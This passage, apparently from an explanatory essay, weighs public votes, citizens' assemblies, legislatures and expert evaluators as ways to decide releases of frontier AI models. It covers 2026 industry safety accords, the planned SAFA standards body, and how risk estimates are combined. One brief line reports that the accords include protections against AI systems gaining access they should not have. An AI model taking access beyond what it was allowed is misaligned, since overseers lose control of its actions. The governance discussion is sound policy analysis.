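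### When the sponsor can ignore the answer

Critics call consultations like these "democracy-washing", because a company gets credit for listening while it chooses the questions and may ignore the answers. Companies can reply that they leave the design to independent researchers and publish the results, so outsiders can hold them to account. Anyone can check, for example, what participants told Meta about romantic chatbots. But publication embarrassed the company only after journalists obtained its secret rules, and by then the chatbots had been in use for some time.

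Governments ignore panels too. In 2019, President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 randomly chosen French citizens to find ways of cutting the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, while respecting social justice. He promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly as regulations. After seven weekends they made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three of them at once, and ministers and legislators weakened many others. For example, the citizens wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. A promised referendum on putting climate protection in the constitution never took place, because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on which verb the amendment should use. When the citizens met again in 2021 to grade the government's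 response, they gave it 3.3 out of 10 on average.

In the government's defense, some of the proposals did become law, and elected legislators are entitled to disagree with 150 unelected people. Macron's mistake was his promise, which he could not make on parliament's behalf. The South Korean panel gave one answer about two building sites, which the government could carry out with a single decision, whereas the French panel made 149 proposals that had to pass through ministries and two houses of parliament. An assembly on AI would be harder to ignore if it had to answer one specific question and a law gave the government a deadline to carry out the answer or publish its reasons for refusing.

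### People outside the room

Even a panel that a government obeys has a weaker claim to consent than an electorate. An American adult would have about a one in 2.7 million chance of being selected for a panel with 100 seats, though defenders of such panels say that everyone's chance is equal. People who dislike the panel's decision also can't vote its members out.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont develops this objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). A panel starts out resembling the population, but resembles it less as its members learn things other people don't know and change their minds. Asking everyone else to accept the result means asking them to defer blindly to strangers whose opinions they may not share.

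This happened in Ontario in 2007. An assembly of 103 citizens chosen by lot studied electoral systems for months and recommended a new one by 94 votes to 8. When the government put the recommendation to a referendum, 63% of voters rejected it. Many of those voters knew little about the proposal, so supporters of assemblies can argue that the members chose better. But if members of an AI assembly approved a model after hearing from its makers, the public might reasonably suspect that the makers had won them over. The public would have more reason to accept the decision if they could watch the hearings and read the minority's reasons.

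Defenders of panels can also point out that courts send people to prison on the verdict of twelve strangers. But a jury applies a law passed by elected legislators, so the comparison is stronger for a panel that applies a standing threshold, such as a legal standard for a company's safeguards, than for one that decides how much risk a whole country should take.

Another solution is to include everyone in the deliberation. The political theorists Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin proposed a "Deliberation Day", on which the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. No country could easily train enough human facilitators for that, so *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an AI-assisted moderator could do their job.

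### Language models in the assembly

Besides moderating, AI could summarize thousands of comments, look for compromises, or even stand in for citizens by predicting what they would say. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions.

Their most important objection is that people on the losing side have less reason to accept a "consensus" written by a language model than the result of a majority vote. In a majority vote, they can see how the votes produced the result. Nobody can trace how a model got from the citizens' statements to the final text, and a second run might produce a different one. Anyone who lost could reasonably suspect that the model was biased or that a hacker had interfered. If the decision is about AI, the model might also come from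 a company that the decision affects.

Lazar and Manuali also doubt that we can learn much about real politics from the successful experiments. The participants mostly discussed how chatbots should talk, and had little to lose. People whose jobs or safety were at stake would be more suspicious of a proposed compromise. Language models also tend to reproduce common opinions and miss rare ones when they summarize. If 2,000 people comment on a new model and three of them are virologists who have noticed the same danger, the summary might leave out the most important point.

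Konya and colleagues' method partly answers the first objection. GPT-4 drafted the clauses, but people revised them and voted on the final text, so someone on the losing side could at least check the last step. The drafting still mattered, because voters could only judge the text they were given.

The case for using AI is stronger when it serves as a moderator, a role Lazar and Manuali themselves consider fairly harmless. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites a study of Stanford's online platform in which participants rated discussions with an AI moderator as highly as those with a human one on several measures, such as whether the group had considered opposing arguments. High ratings don't prove that a discussion was fair, though, and Lazar and Manuali suspect people compromise more readily face to face. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled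 Deliberative Democracy*, adds that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

Replacing citizens with simulated ones has the least support. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested the idea on the South Korean reactor poll. For each AI model in the study, the researchers created 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate in groups of six. The agents' opinions didn't match the real panel's at the start, and they didn't change in the same way. Debating each other didn't consistently bring the agents closer to the real panel than reasoning alone did.

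## Dividing the decision between voters, legislators and experts

Public votes and citizens' assemblies both bypass the representatives voters have already elected. Some of the best arguments against voting on AI models therefore come from people who want more democratic control of AI. They point out that elected legislatures and the agencies they create can study a problem, bargain over it, revise their decision and take the blame if it goes wrong.

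### What legislators can do that a ballot can't

Legislators can order an AI company's executives to testify, ask them follow-up questions and pay staff to check their answers. They can also let an agency inspect test data that the company doesn't want to publish, such as the evidence that METR saw at Anthropic but voters didn't see.

Legislators can also bargain. Suppose that releasing a model would earn 900 people $100 each and cost 10 translators $5,000 each. A public vote on the release alone would either leave the translators with a combined loss of $50,000 or forgo a net gain of $40,000. Legislators could approve the release, tax each winner $60 and pay each translator $5,400, which would leave everyone better off. A ballot text could contain the same deal, but its drafters couldn't adjust it once the campaign had started.

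Separate votes can also produce combinations of results that make little sense. Suppose that 30 of 90 voters want safety tests and a tax to pay for them, 30 want the tests but not the tax, and 30 want neither. The tests pass by 60 to 30 and the tax fails by 60 to 30, so the law requires tests but provides no money for them. Legislators write the budget as well as the law, so they have to find the money for any tests they require.

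California shows how legislators can revise their work. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models liable for some catastrophes. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI policy across the country and abroad. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, helped to lead the governor's expert group, so the report is not entirely neutral about the law's importance.

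Finally, voters can remove legislators who decide badly, a check that direct votes lack. The check is limited because people elect a legislator for positions on many issues at once. Suppose that 70 of 100 voters want strict rules for AI and 30 don't. Only 5 of the 70 would switch candidates over the rules, but 10 of the 30 would, because they work for AI companies. A candidate who opposes the rules then gains 10 votes and loses 5, although a separate vote on the rules would pass by 70 to 30. The example is plausible, since voters in a September 2026 poll ranked AI last of 13 issues. Direct votes are most useful on issues where most people have a view but few choose their representatives by it.

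### Himmelreich's five objections

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich made the best-known case against broad participation before ChatGPT existed, in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022). He opposes the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use. His five objections concern participation in general, and some apply better than others to a public vote on a frontier model.

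The most basic objection is that the demand for public participation in AI rests on weak grounds. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) reconstruct Himmelreich's version of this argument in *Beyond Participatory AI*. Participation takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. It would be justified if AI coerced people, had pervasive effects on their lives or drew them into new systems of cooperation, but Himmelreich thinks AI does none of these. When a court uses an algorithm, for example, the coercion comes from the court.

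Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts depend on it. Calling this coercion stretches the word, since people can't opt out of electricity either. They argue more convincingly that a technology's effects can't be separated from those of the society that uses it, so it is wrong to attribute them to society alone. This is even clearer for frontier models. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the epidemic would harm people who had never used the model, and it might not have happened without the model. Himmelreich's objection is therefore weaker against a vote on catastrophic risk than against public involvement in designing a hiring algorithm.

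Himmelreich also considers more participation redundant, because democracies already have institutions that govern technology. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, answer that laws leave many important choices open. For example, a law requiring watermarks on everything AI produces doesn't mean the public has agreed to let companies replace translators with AI. But they accept that where a legitimate law explicitly allows or forbids something, no further democratic decision is necessary in principle. Whether a vote is redundant therefore depends on how much the law already covers. US law covers very little about the release of frontier models, though Congress could change that without a referendum.

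The third objection is that participation takes time, money and connections that the most disadvantaged people lack, so most participants will be people who have them. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them to help govern AI rather than design it, which takes less work. Voting takes even less, but if 100 million voters each spent two hours studying a model, they would use 200 million hours, about as much as 100,000 people work in a year. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* proposes indirect democratic oversight for this reason. A vote on a standing threshold would also save time, because voters would study the question once instead of at every release.

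Himmelreich also calls broad participation "morally myopic" and says it creates oversights of its own. For instance, a national electorate might ignore the danger a model poses to foreigners. But legislators depend on the same voters, so they have much the same reason to ignore it.

The last objection is that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it, such as algorithms that discriminate against job applicants. Wielinga and Buijsman, who defend democratizing AI, think that a process in which oppressed groups have real influence would probably help, though they accept that there may be better ways. They add that collective decisions, especially those made by majority vote, are unlikely to be enough on their own. Their argument therefore gives little support to a simple yes-or-no ballot.

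How much the objections matter depends on why someone wants the public to decide. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of reasons for preferring democratic decisions to expert ones. The first is that experts might make worse decisions, for example by increasing inequality. The second is that it might be wrong for experts to impose their values on everyone else, however good the results. For someone who cares only about results, high costs and moral blind spots count heavily against a vote. Someone who objects to experts imposing their values may accept a somewhat worse decision, but could also be satisfied with a decision by elected legislators.

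In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues classify eight common arguments against democratizing AI as misconceptions, but agree that democratization may have drawbacks. Himmelreich writes that the question is "not so much whether AI should be democratized but how", and wants to make the administrative and executive side of government more democratic. *Power to the People?* (2022), which is more sympathetic to participation, also leaves some decisions to democratic institutions and laws.

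### What the institutions did in 2026

Himmelreich's alternative works only if those institutions act. At the federal level in 2026, they mostly left AI safety to the companies.

On September 29, President Trump published an accord with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. They include independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining access they shouldn't have, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), which also reports that Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes a moral obligation, which nobody can enforce in court. Trump told reporters that the companies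 are "going to be policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already working on a body that would do some of the policing, with the planned name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the companies hope to launch SAFA by early 2027, without government oversight.

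They had first wanted the government to take part. Li (2026), summarizing The Information's reporting for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, writes that the White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator. The plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and define which models count as frontier models. Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry still worry that SAFA could raise a barrier to entry and make it hard for competitors, especially open-source developers, to help set the standards.

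SAFA is modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). But FINRA works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which must approve its rules and can overturn its penalties. The law also requires most brokers to join FINRA. If SAFA has no such agency above it, a company that dislikes a ruling can leave.

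Something similar happened in Britain. In early December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia agreed to ten principles for responsible AI. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted the principles after King Charles had invited the companies to a meeting. Neither the foundation nor the king is elected.

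In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Legislators can narrow a proposal that lacks the votes to pass, whereas the sponsors of an initiative would have to start again.

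These events show that Congress was slow, not that legislatures in general can't deal with AI. California's legislature passed SB 53 and Adam's Law within about a year.

### Does a slow or captured government justify a direct vote?

An initiative usually needs only a majority of voters, while most federal bills need a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. But there are no federal initiatives, so even a deadlocked Congress would have to agree to hold a national vote. Some states, including California, do allow initiatives. California's legislature has been far more active on AI than Congress has, though, so the state is one of the places that least need a public vote to get around deadlock. A vote isn't necessarily quick, either, since the OpenAI measure would have taken 333 days from filing to election.

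Regulators are captured when they serve the industry they are supposed to supervise. The story of the stalled executive order, if accurate, suggests that two chief executives had more influence over the White House than the large majorities of people polled. Capture is a stronger reason for a direct vote than slowness is, because waiting won't fix it. But a captured agency would also be responsible for enforcing whatever voters passed, and might do so halfheartedly.

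Voters could avoid this by changing what happens when the agency does nothing. Suppose a law lets companies release a model unless the agency objects within 30 days. A company then benefits if the agency has too few staff to read the company's test results. If the law instead forbids the release until the agency approves it, the company will want the agency to have enough staff. The company may still lobby for lenient officials, so voters could also require the agency to publish the reasons for its decisions and bar evaluators from taking money from developers.

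Companies could hand over some decisions without waiting for governments. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulation alone is insufficient because AI companies know more about their models, can act faster and operate across borders, and because some governments are undemocratic. It calls for companies to use democratic processes as well. But a company can take back decisions it handed over voluntarily. Facebook ended its user votes when they became inconvenient, and Anthropic rewrote its safety commitments without asking anyone.

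### Voters set the limit, experts estimate the risk

Many people who have thought about the problem conclude that the public should decide what it wants from AI and how much risk is acceptable, experts should estimate the risk of each model, and an accountable body should compare the estimate with the limit. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI systems in cities, proposes that residents should have power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, while experts work within those boundaries. Ovadya and colleagues agree that nobody wants an amateur to diagnose an illness, but add that many choices about AI that seem technical, such as what goals to give a system, depend heavily on values.

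The Netherlands has long divided decisions about flood protection in roughly this way. Dutch law required the sea defenses of the most populous part of Holland to withstand a storm surge expected only once in 10,000 years. Parliament chose that standard, engineers calculated how high the water would rise, and regional water boards, most of whose members are elected, maintained many of the dikes. The engineers had more than a century of tide records, though even these leave estimates of such a rare surge quite uncertain, and nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes.

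In an invented example, voters have passed a law that permits a model's release only if the chance that it will cause a catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000. The law defines a catastrophe as an event in which the model's help leads to at least 10,000 deaths within two years. Five evaluators study a new model and estimate the chance at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 50,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 100. The law doesn't specify how to combine these estimates, so the agency has to choose a method.

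| Method | Combined estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lowest estimate | 1 in 100,000 | Release |
| Take the median, or middle estimate | 1 in 20,000 | Release |
| Take the geometric mean (multiply the five chances and take the fifth root) | About 1 in 7,200 | No release |
| Take the ordinary average | About 1 in 470 | No release |
| Take the highest estimate | 1 in 100 | No release |

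The voters' limit is the same in every row, but the decision depends on whose estimate counts and who appoints the evaluators. If the agency replaced the evaluator with the highest estimate with a second person who said 1 in 100,000, the geometric mean would fall to about 1 in 29,000 and the company could release the model.

The ordinary average makes sense if each evaluator is equally likely to be right, because a one-in-five chance that the true risk is 1 in 100 already amounts to a risk of 1 in 500, whatever the other four think. But a single evaluator who wants to stop the release can do so by exaggerating. The median is the same whether she says 1 in 100 or 1 in 2, but using it means the agency will ignore her even if she has noticed a danger that the others missed.

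If the agency considers only the highest and lowest estimates, it would have to be more than 99% sure that the highest is wrong to stay within the limit of 1 in 10,000. If it gives the highest estimate a probability *w* of being right, the overall risk is *w*/100 + (1 − *w*)/100,000, which is within the limit only if *w* is below about 0.9%.

Past releases alone can't establish that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, because the agency would need about 30,000 similar releases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident of it. The estimates therefore rest on tests, theories and judgment, so the agency has to decide whether it would be worse to refuse a safe model or permit a dangerous one, a question about values that voters had, in theory, already answered.

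Value judgments are also needed before the evaluation begins. If rival models already give attackers the same help, one evaluator may count the whole danger and another only what the new model adds. Their estimates could differ by a factor of 100 even if they agree on every fact. The definition of catastrophe matters too. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that kills 10,000 people means one expected death per release, while the same chance of an event that kills everybody on Earth means about 800,000. And a limit on the risk of each release doesn't limit the total risk. If companies released 500 models, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5%, assuming the risks were independent.

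The division of labor is still useful. Evaluators who estimated the risk at 1 in 2,000 would know that it was above the limit, whereas without a limit they could disagree about whether it was low enough. But voters need to approve more than a number. The law could define the catastrophe, set a limit for each year as well as each release, and permit a release only if at least four of five evaluators consider the risk low enough. In the example only three do, so the company would have to wait. A citizens' assembly might be better than a petition committee at working out such a rule, because its members have time to try it on examples. The agency would then have to publish every estimate and the reasons for it, so that courts and legislators could check whether the agency had followed the rule.

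### How much power each option transfers

Ovadya and colleagues based their Democracy Levels scale on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control passes step by step from the driver to the car. Here it passes from a "unilateral authority", such as an AI company or a regulator, to a democratic process. Applied to the conditions for releasing a model, the levels look like this:

- **L0:** The company sets the conditions alone.
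- **L1:** A democratic process informs the company, which interprets the advice as it likes.
- **L2:** The process produces complete conditions. They take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance.
- **L3:** The result is binding, and the company can't veto it.
- **L4:** A binding process starts automatically when something specified happens, for example when the company plans to release a new model.
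- **L5:** Democratic bodies also control when and how such processes take place, under a system of checks and balances.

The same authority can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues imagine a company that is at L2 for releasing new models and L4 for the rules that govern their behavior. The table lists five ways to decide whether to release a model, with a level for each. The levels are a matter of judgment, because Ovadya and colleagues don't discuss these exact options.

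| Option | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote | L1 | Officials decide what to do with the result |
| Binding vote on thresholds | L3, or L4 if the law requires regular renewal votes | The limit binds, but others apply it to each model |
| License from an agency created by the legislature | Unclear | Depends on whether elected government counts as the authority or as the democratic process |
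| Binding vote on each model | L4 | Every planned release triggers a vote |
| Assembly that can trigger a binding referendum | Between L4 and L5 | Citizens decide when to vote, but not how the system works |

The license is hard to place on the scale. An agency that decides without consulting the public looks like L0 with a different authority in charge. But voters elect the legislators who created the agency and can change its powers, and courts can review its decisions, which resembles the checks and balances of L5. Ovadya and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that their scale fits participatory democracy better than representative democracy, and answer that it doesn't favor any theory of democracy. But people who disagree about whether a legislature speaks for the public will also disagree about the license's level.

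A higher level isn't always better. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, reaches L4 when it makes binding decisions about individual posts, but it wasn't designed to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately, using questions such as whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can legally bind itself, and whether the public trusts the result. They warn that raising the level of a poor process can bind everyone to a bad decision. A vote on each model would rank higher than an advisory vote, but would do more damage if voters were misled.

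Their advice on choosing a level also supports voting on thresholds rather than on individual models. They see a stronger case for a democratic decision when it affects outsiders who can't easily opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. One example is the safety threshold that increasingly capable models must meet before release. They count emergencies and private technical matters as reasons for a lower level. Under such a scheme, voters could set the risk limit for models like Fable 5 and renew it every few years, while officials could still suspend a model within three days and explain their decision to the legislature afterwards.
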